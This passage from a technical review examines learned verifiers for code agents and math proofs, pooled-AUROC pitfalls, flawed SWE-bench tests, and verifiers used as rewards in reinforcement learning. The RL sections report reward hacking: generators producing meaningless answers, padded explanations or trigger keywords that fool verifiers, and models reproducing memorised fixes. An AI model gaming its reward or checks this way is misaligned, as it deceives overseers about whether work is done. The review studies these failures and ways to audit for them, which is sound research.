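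The amount of training data mattered most when there were many candidates. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong attempts that received very high scores, as OpenAI did for its 2021 verifiers. Beyond 25,000 attempts, more data improved selection only slightly.

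An agent's attempt can be too long for the verifier's context window, a problem that math verifiers rarely face. An attempt that doesn't fit gets no score, so the system cannot select it even if it is correct. With a window of 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of the attempts fit, and best-of-32 reached 67.4%, barely more than a single attempt by Max. With 64,000 tokens, 88.3% fit and the result rose to 70.6%. With 256,000, all of them fit and it reached 74.4%.

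### Agents that supplied no training data

Max supplied some of SWE-RM's training data, so the gain with Max does not show that SWE-RM works on a stronger agent absent from that data. One agent in the tests, OpenHands-LM-32B, supplied none of the data. SWE-RM reached 48.8% with it, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier verifier, but this agent is weaker than both Qwen models.

The closest thing to the missing test is how earlier verifiers did on the two Qwen agents. SWE-Gym and DeepSWE are open projects that trained readers before SWE-RM. DeepSWE also has a test-based verifier, as does a third system, Agentless. The last column gives each reader's AUROC, the chance that a correct patch outscores a wrong one:

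| Verifier | Flash, best-of-32 | Max, best-of-32 | AUROC on Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% | |
| Agentless, tests | 52.6% | 65.0% | |
| DeepSWE, tests | 54.6% | 67.6% | |
| SWE-Gym, reader | 51.2% | 65.4% | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE, reader | 53.2% | 66.2% | 0.740 |
| SWE-RM, reader | 62.0% | 74.6% | 0.768 |

With the stronger agent, the two earlier verifiers, from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, did no better than picking an attempt at random. This resembles the 15-model experiment, in which verifiers helped strong generators least, but it may have other causes. SWE-Gym's verifier has a 32,000-token context window, and SWE-RM did little better when limited to the same length. DeepSWE's window is 76,000 tokens, so length explains less of its result. SWE-Gym's verifier was also trained on only 2,636 attempts. Shum and colleagues ran the comparison to evaluate their own verifier,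 SWE-RM.

Kwok and colleagues tested a prompted verifier on patches from newer agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Individually, these models resolved between 75.8% and 76.8% of the issues. The verifier's choices resolved 78.2%, and perfect choices would have resolved 84.4%. The verifier's choices resolved seven more issues than the Opus patches alone.

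The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) explores the repository with tools before it gives a verdict, so it can look up code that appears in neither the patch nor the record. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scores patches against criteria written for each issue. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to judge patches written by much smaller Qwen models, so its verifiers are stronger than its generators. *LatentSift* (2026) saves tokens by filtering the candidates before a trained reader scores the rest.

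### Why pooled accuracy misleads

On Max's attempts, the AUROC of SWE-Gym's verifier is only 0.016 below SWE-RM's, but the patches it selected resolved 9 percentage points fewer issues. One reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated the AUROC over all 16,000 attempts together, so nearly every pair of patches compared comes from two different issues. In use, a verifier only has to choose among patches for the same issue.

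A verifier can have a high pooled AUROC even if it selects among an issue's patches no better than chance. Suppose nine of ten patches are correct for an easy issue, and one of ten is correct for a hard issue. The verifier gives every patch for the easy issue 0.9 and every patch for the hard issue 0.1, so its scores reflect only which issue is easier. Pairing each of the ten correct patches with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The correct patch scores higher in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the wrong patch scores higher in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each issue, all scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

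Real verifiers do this to a lesser degree. R2E-Gym's reader is the patch verifier from the first section, which had an AUROC of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within issues. Iyengar examined its scores on 492 issues, with 22 attempts at each. An issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of its attempts that were correct, so the reader tended to give higher scores on easier issues.

The effect on selection is easy to calculate for two attempts. By the formula from the first section, choosing the higher-scoring one improves on a single attempt by

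gain = p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1).

For an issue that the agent resolves half the time, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a gain of 12.5 points. The pooled AUROC of 0.79 would give 14.5, overstating the gain by about a sixth. Iyengar's best-of-16 forecast was 5.3 points too high when he used pooled score distributions. The error fell to 2.4 points when he let the scores shift from issue to issue.

Pooled AUROC is more relevant when a developer has one patch for each of many issues and wants to know which to trust. Recognizing easy issues helps in that case.

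Even the AUROC within issues is an incomplete guide to best-of-32 performance, which depends mainly on the highest scores. Shum and colleagues describe two early verifiers that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, although their pooled AUROCs differed by 0.095. They used this example to argue that selection results alone don't show whether a verifier is suitable for training an agent. It also shows that a large difference in pooled AUROC may make almost no difference to selection.

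### Flawed tests in the benchmark

All of these figures depend on the benchmark's tests labeling patches correctly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 issues, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). The audit left out the other 362 issues, so the rate for the whole benchmark is known only to be at least 16%.

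The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited issues, was a test that only one particular implementation can pass. For an issue in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behavior that the description doesn't specify. For example, the tests for one SymPy issue cover two bugs besides the one described.

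Suppose four of ten patches fix the Pylint issue, and only one of those four happens to use the required name. A verifier that gives the four the same high score and the other six a low one has made no mistakes. Yet its selection counts as correct only a quarter of the time, and its measured AUROC on the issue is 0.83 instead of 1.

Flaws like these probably matter less for R2E-Gym's agent, which may never have passed the tests for most of the affected issues. In that case, the flaws would lower every score in R2E-Gym's table equally, including the score for perfect selection. For the strongest agents, the flaws account for much of the remaining room for improvement. If no patch could pass on the 82 issues, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Perfect selection from the three patches in Kwok and colleagues' test reached 84.4%, so at least four of the 82 issues had a patch that passed.

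A model can pass such tests by guessing the required name or by remembering the official fix from its training data. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some issues. A verifier might remember fixes too, though the audit did not examine this. It would then partly be comparing patches with the fix it remembered.

Verifiers that read patches are also trained on labels from tests. Shum and colleagues removed training issues that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those issues were often too strict. This filter still keeps issues where one attempt happened to match overly strict tests and other valid patches failed, so the verifier learns to reject correct patches on those issues.

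The audit gives little information about the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests, because it covered issues that o3 often failed. Tests that are too lenient would make an issue look easy, so such issues were less likely to be included.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, marks it "Flawed". Comparisons between verifiers on the same patches are safer than the absolute scores, because every verifier is scored against the same labels. Bad labels alone could explain a difference of one or two points, which is five to ten issues, but they are unlikely to explain the 7-point advantage of combining tests with reading.

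## Learned verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdicts as the reward for training the generator, whereas most of the systems described so far used the verifier only to choose among solutions. Developers usually train on problems with known answers, so they can use a reference-based verifier, which only has to compare the generator's answer with the known one. (DeepSeekMath-V2, covered in the next section, rewards proofs that have no reference answer.) Comparing answers is easier than judging a solution without a reference, but it still allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better.

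### The training loop

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works in rounds:

1. The generator writes a group of solutions, often eight, to each of many problems.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward, normally 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.
3. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the solution's advantage.
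4. An update to the generator's parameters makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight solutions, the average is 0.25, so the accepted solutions have an advantage of +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25 before the division. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

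Training tests a verifier much harder than best-of-n does. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain kind of nonsense that the generator writes once in a million attempts. In best-of-100, the chance that it appears at all is 0.01%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a generator on eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems per round, or about 3.7 million solutions in 450 rounds. Among that many solutions, the nonsense has a 97% chance of appearing at least once. Each time the verifier accepts it, the update makes the generator more likely to write it again. Best-of-n selection doesn't update the generator, so false positives, such as those that limit repeated sampling of code, don't become more common in its output.

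### Constant error rates weaken the signal

If the verifier's true and false positive rates, t and f, are constant, a generator with solve rate p earns an expected reward of

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, raising the solve rate from 30% to 40% raises the expected reward from 0.41 to 0.48, a gain of 7 points instead of the 10 a perfect verifier would give. Subtracting the group average removes the constant f, so f affects training only through the factor t − f. When t − f is positive, correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones, and training moves in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but with a weaker signal. When it is zero there is no signal, and when it is negative training favors wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, reports that experiments on code generation agree with all three predictions.

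### When one kind of mistake earns more than a correct solution

The formula is not enough if the verifier accepts some mistakes much more often than others. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions, 10% of ordinary mistakes, and 95% of one rare kind of mistake. At the start of training, 30% of solutions are correct and one in a thousand contains the rare mistake. On these solutions, t is 0.9 and f is about 0.1, so the verifier looks very good.

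As a simple model of training, let each update multiply the probability of each kind of solution by e^r, where r is the verifier's acceptance rate for that kind, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

| Updates | Correct solutions | Average reward | f on the generator's current mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.34 | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.90 | 84% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.92 | 95% |
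| 200 | 1% | 0.95 | 95% |

Training seems to work at first because it removes the ordinary mistakes. But the rare mistake earns 0.05 more reward than a correct solution, which is enough for it to replace correct solutions over many updates. The average reward never falls, so someone watching only the reward would not notice the problem. A short trial run would not reveal it either.

### Comparing rules with models

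Huang and colleagues compared reference-based verifiers on fixed sets of answers and then in training. For the fixed sets, they took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, collected two solutions to each problem, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people who checked a sample of 1,000.

Rule-based verifiers are programs that use handwritten rules to compare a generated answer with a reference answer. Almost every answer they accepted was right, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. One rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger generators, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

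A language model can recognize many of these equivalent forms, so Huang and colleagues trained with a hybrid verifier that applies the rules first and uses a model to judge only the answers the rules reject. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B. At each checkpoint, the team drew 1,000 training problems, had the current generator solve them, and had GPT-4o regrade the answers. If the verifier's reward diverges from the reward based on GPT-4o's grades, the generator is probably exploiting the verifier.

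The team also attacked each verifier directly, using 471 problems and 13 types of meaningless or manipulative answer. In the table below, precision and t refer to answers the rules had rejected, and attack success is the average for the six attack types the paper presents as representative. The last column gives accuracy on AIME 2024 after training.

| Model added to the rules | Precision | t | Attack success | Exploited in training | AIME 2024 |
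|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | No | 15.3% |
| Untrained 1.5B, generative | 68% | 49% | 18% | No | 20.4% |
| Same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 22% | Yes | 17.8% |
| xVerify-3B, discriminative | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | No | 21.7% |

With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward surged after about 450 rounds, while GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. Accuracy then collapsed, but the table does not show this because it gives the run's best checkpoint. The same verifier also failed after about 400 rounds on a second math training set and after about 200 on science questions. On the science test, the generator ended at 35.9%, down from 36.4% before training. Training with rules alone reached 41.4%.

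GPT-4o, too, sometimes accepts meaningless answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports an average false positive rate of 14.6% for GPT-4o on single symbols and generic opening phrases. In these runs, though, lower test scores confirmed the results of its regrading.

### Accuracy and robustness

Fine-tuning improved both the precision and the true positive rate of the 1.5B verifier, but the generator exploited only the fine-tuned version. xVerify-3B was even more accurate, yet the generator did not exploit it, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. The smaller xVerify-0.5B accepted the same share of correct answers as the fine-tuned verifier (62%), with similar precision, but each of the six types of attack fooled it at most 0.4% of the time.

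Huang and colleagues suggest that generative verifiers are easier to fool because they write reasoning before the verdict, and a strange answer can steer that reasoning. Written reasoning improved the verifiers in Google DeepMind's 2024 work, but those verifiers had to find errors without a reference answer. Checking whether two answers match takes less reasoning, so writing it out may help less. However, the evidence for discriminative verifiers comes from one family of models and one training run, and xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in its training data.

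Larger models tended to resist the attacks better, but not always. The attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B and 12.0% of the time against a math-specialized model of the same size.

The attack tests also predicted poorly what happened in training. The untrained verifier was nearly as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, but the generator did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues think their generator was too weak to find its weaknesses, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same generator found weaknesses in the fine-tuned verifier. One of the two main exploits it discovered was long meaningless text, even though fine-tuning had cut the success rate of that attack from 20.8% to 10.6%. Testing with fixed attacks can show that a verifier is vulnerable, but not whether a particular generator will learn to exploit it.

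### False negatives as lost signal

If the rules reject 14% of correct answers and accept almost no wrong ones, t − f is high overall, at about 0.86, but the rejections are concentrated on some problems. When the rules can't recognize the usual form of a problem's correct answer, all eight solutions may get a reward of 0, and then the generator learns nothing from that problem.

Recovering correct answers that the rules reject helps training. Adding the untrained 1.5B model to the rules raised average accuracy on six math test sets from 55.0% to 57.3%, and more training with the rules alone did not close the gap. On science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of correct answers, adding a different, trained verifier raised accuracy from 41.4% to 45.0%. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 rejected solutions, 38.5% of which were correct. Training with the false negatives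 repaired gave a score of 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the repair.

Generators can also learn to avoid false negatives. In one experiment in the review, a generator began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. This takes some learning time but does not reward wrong mathematics. In a coding experiment with t − f fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier.

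### Noise that training tolerates

Random errors in the reward can do surprisingly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without any reversals. With those reversals, a correct solution is rewarded with probability t = 0.6 and an incorrect one with probability f = 0.4, so the gap in average reward between them is only a fifth of what it would be without errors.

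Part of such a gain may not come from the verifier. The review also covers experiments in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH from random rewards, perhaps because it had seen the test problems before. In the 40% experiment, though, the model could not learn when half of the rewards were reversed, so the signal that remained at 40% does seem to have mattered. Other models tolerate fewer reversed rewards. For example, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

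The outcome changes when the verifier's acceptance depends on something the generator can produce at will. The review describes arithmetic experiments in which researchers built such a flaw into the verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier. With a different trigger phrase, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the generator did not exploit it. A flaw is therefore dangerous if the generator happens to find it often enough and if exploiting it earns more reward than solving the problem, and an average error rate does not measure either condition.

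### Rewarding wrong programs

Errors in unit tests are persistent, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether such errors harm training, fixing the main predictions and analysis in advance. One group of runs used the original MBPP tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used the additional tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each group had five runs, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps.

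About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. A detailed audit found that roughly half of these programs were wrong, while the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests or invalid inputs. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward in training than the additional tests did. On new tasks, however, models trained on the two sets of tests differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The new tasks were graded with the additional tests, which should if anything favor the models trained on them, so the small difference is more convincing.

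The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other models, although for one of those the test could easily have missed a small rise. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made without creating new kinds.

Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one, so the reward does not push the model from one toward the other. The exception is a group in which every passing program is wrong, and such groups made up 12% to 14% of those with any passing program. The gaps in the tests were probably also too specific to exploit widely, because a wrong program that passes one task's tests does not help with the next task. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones trained for longer might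 behave differently.

### How equal rewards can still favor errors

A shortcut that works on every problem can spread even if it earns no more than a correct solution. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), derive when this happens.

In the simplest case of their formula, the model has one adjustable parameter for each of three outcomes: a correct solution, with probability g, an accepted error, with probability h, and a rejected solution. Under ordinary gradient updates, the logarithm of h/g changes at the rate

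(1 − g − h)(h − g).

The ratio of the more common accepted outcome to the less common one grows, whereas the update rule in the earlier table would have kept it fixed. In a language model, the outcomes also share parameters, so an update that favors correct solutions over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. Accepted errors can then increase relative to correct solutions even if they start out less common. In one simulation, correctness rose when errors initially made up 10% of accepted solutions, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

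The team also trained a 0.5B language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a mixture that included equal numbers of copied hints and correct solutions. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The accepted errors in Zhang's work earned the same reward as correct solutions too, but were less common and varied by task.

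### Measuring the true reward exactly

In most experiments, researchers have to estimate the true reward with a better verifier, which may itself be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action depending on ten features of the situation, such as which tool a program tries to use. The generator explains the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so researchers can compute exactly which features mattered. The true reward gives an explanation credit for naming those features and subtracts credit for naming irrelevant ones.

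They trained a 4B model for 150 updates against the exact verifier and several flawed ones. The model's true score on unfamiliar sets of rules was 0.731 at the start. The table gives the score after training, averaged where there were two runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.858 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
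| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.663 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.653 |

The last verifier does not penalize irrelevant features, so the generator learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run, it went from naming about five features to between eight and nine. In the other, the verifier's average score on the unfamiliar rules reached 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

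The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because the generator nearly always stated the decision correctly. In 137 of the 150 updates, all the explanations in each group got the same reward, which left no training signal.

Random errors on 15% of features did almost as much damage as the exploited verifier. This is weaker evidence against tolerance for noise than it appears, because an explanation involves ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one error (1 − 0.85^10). The errors also changed a score with many possible values instead of a yes or no, so the formula for constant t and f does not apply directly. The noisy verifier's scores were lower than the true ones, which would at least prompt a developer to investigate, whereas the exploited verifier gave near-perfect scores.

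### Auditing before and during training

Arunkumar and colleagues found they could predict the kind of failure before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often a verifier scored the worse of two explanations above the better one, counting ties as half. The rate was 21% for the verifier that ignored padding, 50% for the one that checked only the decision, and about 2% to 4% for verifiers with a missing rule. They also recorded whether a verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The generator exploited the verifiers that both ranked explanations badly and scored them too high.

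In ten repetitions with other software and models, the verifier that ignored padding always lowered the true score relative to exact training, clearly in seven of them. The size of the loss was less predictable, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments.

Zhang's simpler audit samples 16 programs per task from the model before training and counts how many of those that pass the original tests fail the additional ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the rewarded false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a developer could remove many of these by repairing the tests for a few tasks. The stricter tests barely improved the trained model, so the repair would probably mainly make the reward a more accurate measure of progress.

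Audits before training cannot cover mistakes the generator has not yet made. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect these mistakes from the training record alone, even if it includes every problem, solution and verdict. The verdicts, and therefore the record, would be the same whether all the accepted solutions were correct or some were wrong. Detecting accepted errors requires separate information about correctness, such as a person's judgment or GPT-4o's regrading.

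Their remedy uses such information to lower the probability of errors that an audit has found, after removing any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in accepted solutions. In the digit task, auditing every accepted solution raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. A quarter was probably enough because the shortcut was the same in every problem. Errors that differ from task to task, like those in Zhang's programs, might need far more auditing. The audits in this experiment were also always right, and the theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct solution.

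Occasional use of a trusted verifier gave weaker results in the arithmetic experiments with built-in flaws. According to *Checking the Checkers*, using one at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger.

### Combining rules with models

Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar system, TinyV, that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step. Another method has a small verifier check only about a tenth of the answers the rules reject. It uses the results to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and corrects the updates accordingly. When the rules' errors depended on answer format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

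Hybrid verifiers send answers that the rules reject to a model, which makes the final decision. This corrects false negatives but can add false positives, because the model may accept a meaningless answer that the rules rejected. A generator could therefore exploit the fine-tuned verifier even though a nearly error-free set of rules checked its answers first. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they already recognize most correct answers, and using a discriminative model where a model is necessary.

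### Retraining on the generator's current outputs

A verifier can also learn from exploits. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers searched for short texts that made a language-model judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused before. But a new search found other texts that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough.

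The choice of training examples matters, because the verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments had also been fine-tuned. It was trained on judgments of a capable 32B model's answers, which probably included little or no nonsense. A verifier trained only on sensible answers may not reject the strange ones that a generator later discovers. Adding the generator's latest outputs to the training data would address this, but they need correct labels, and the verifier can't reliably provide those once the generator has learned to exploit it.

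## DeepSeekMath-V2, a verifier for written proofs

Most of the training runs in the previous section rewarded a generator for reaching a known answer. A theorem has no answer to compare, because every attempt to prove, for example, that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same statement, whether the argument is valid or circular.

A right answer can also rest on flawed reasoning. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 16/63 into 1/3, which is wrong. An outcome verifier would learn to accept the first calculation. Flaws in competition solutions are usually less obvious. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) describe models that assume what they have to prove, check a few small cases instead of all of them, add assumptions to the problem,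 or cite lemmas that don't exist.

In early 2025, models were much better at finding correct final answers than at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest with six proof problems. All the models scored poorly, although the leading one did about as well as top human competitors in contests that grade only final answers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, the best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest.

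### Training on expert grades

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for written proofs and then used it to train a generator. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with an archive of math contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample:

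- 1 for a complete proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't get a 1.

The verifier reads the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It lists the errors it finds and then gives its own score, s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier earns

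reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This reward discourages hedging. If there is a 70% chance that a proof deserves a 1 and a 30% chance that it deserves a 0, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, while a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

The reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 gets full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's 2024 verifier made this kind of mistake in the problem about John and Jim. Invented errors matter more here than in best-of-n because the generator will use the criticisms to revise its proofs.

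Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's written analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier earns little or nothing if it scores a proof correctly but invents an error.

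On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had just been trained to get higher scores from it, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. The second check may have made the verifier's criticisms more truthful, but the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

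The verifier's score then served as the reward for a proof generator. When the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m).

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verification score for the generator's written assessment. With the correct format and m = 1, the rewards are:

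| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and an even higher one for a better proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing its own errors before it finishes.

The formula uses the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the generator earns 1.00 if it also gives the proof a 1, but at most 0.88 if it gives it 0.5 and 0.76 if it gives it 0. This reward therefore trains the generator to miss the same errors the verifier does.

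### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. In the last two rounds of training, the system labeled new proofs by itself:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports errors, the meta-verifier checks it m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a confirmed error, the label is 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

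This relies on the fact that a flaw one analysis misses may turn up in another, and that checking a reported error is easier than finding one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the process needs both steps. Suppose that n is 64 and k is 2, that the runs err independently, and that all critical analyses of a proof give the same score. Each analysis has an 8% chance of reporting a false error in a correct proof. Without the second check, 99.5% of correct proofs would get at least one false report. If the meta-verifier confirms only 5% of the false reports, 77% of correct proofs get a label of 1, about 20% fall into the undecided group, and 3% get a wrong label. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof, and the meta-verifier confirms 90% of these findings, the process labels the flawed proof correctly 98% of the time.

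Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no error rate.

### Competition results and their graders

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and analyzes each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, selects eight analyses of each, and uses each selected analysis to write a separate revision of the proof. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

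| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The third is 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. Mathematical experts engaged by DeepSeek, rather than the contests' juries, graded the proof that the system ranked highest for each problem. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, but the rival systems' scores came from the Google DeepMind team that built the benchmark.

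Other results depend on grades from DeepSeek's own verifier. It graded proofs for 91 in-house problems, on which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. It also graded proofs for problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, which improved as the generator revised them more times. A generator trained to score well with this verifier has an advantage when the same verifier grades its proofs.

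The 2025 Putnam provides some independent evidence. The MathArena team submitted solutions from a later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, which used DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure of repeated checking and revision. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the official jury, which knew that language models had written the solutions, gave V3.2-Speciale's solutions 86%. That score would have placed the model among the top three human participants. The result supports the procedure but is only weak evidence about the original verifier, since the model was different.

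### Whether the verifier kept pace

In each round of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, the team trained the verifier first and then started the generator from a copy of it. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both. The verifier kept pace with the generator largely because it received the generator's improvements in this way. In the competition search, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore not a case of a weak verifier judging a strong generator.

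The verifier's advantage over the generator came from more computation. Sixty-four analyses can find an error that the model missed while writing the proof, and training on the resulting labels lets the next verifier find such errors in fewer attempts. The competition results suggest that this worked for many errors. The proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real flaws in its attempts at the problems it didn't solve.

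Repeating the analysis cannot find an error that the model always misses. Suppose half of 1,000 proofs are flawed. Each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the error in 450 of the flawed proofs and no chance in the other 50. After 64 independent analyses, only about one of the 450 still looks correct, but all of the 50 do. If every correct proof also gets a label of 1, about 9% of the proofs with that label are wrong, and more analyses would barely change this. The next verifier learns to accept the 50, and the generator gets full reward for writing similar proofs. Weaver's judges also shared many mistakes, but those mistakes did not become training labels. Having people grade a random sample of accepted proofs in every round would reveal such errors.

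### Rejecting a proof after one reported error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, examine a simpler rule, first published in 2025. The verifier checks a proof several times, and a single reported error is enough to reject it. (The score formula called pessimistic verification in Montgomery and colleagues' work is a different method.)

Majority voting barely improved verification in their tests. Suppose one check finds a given error 30% of the time. A majority of nine checks would find it only 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine would find it 96% of the time.

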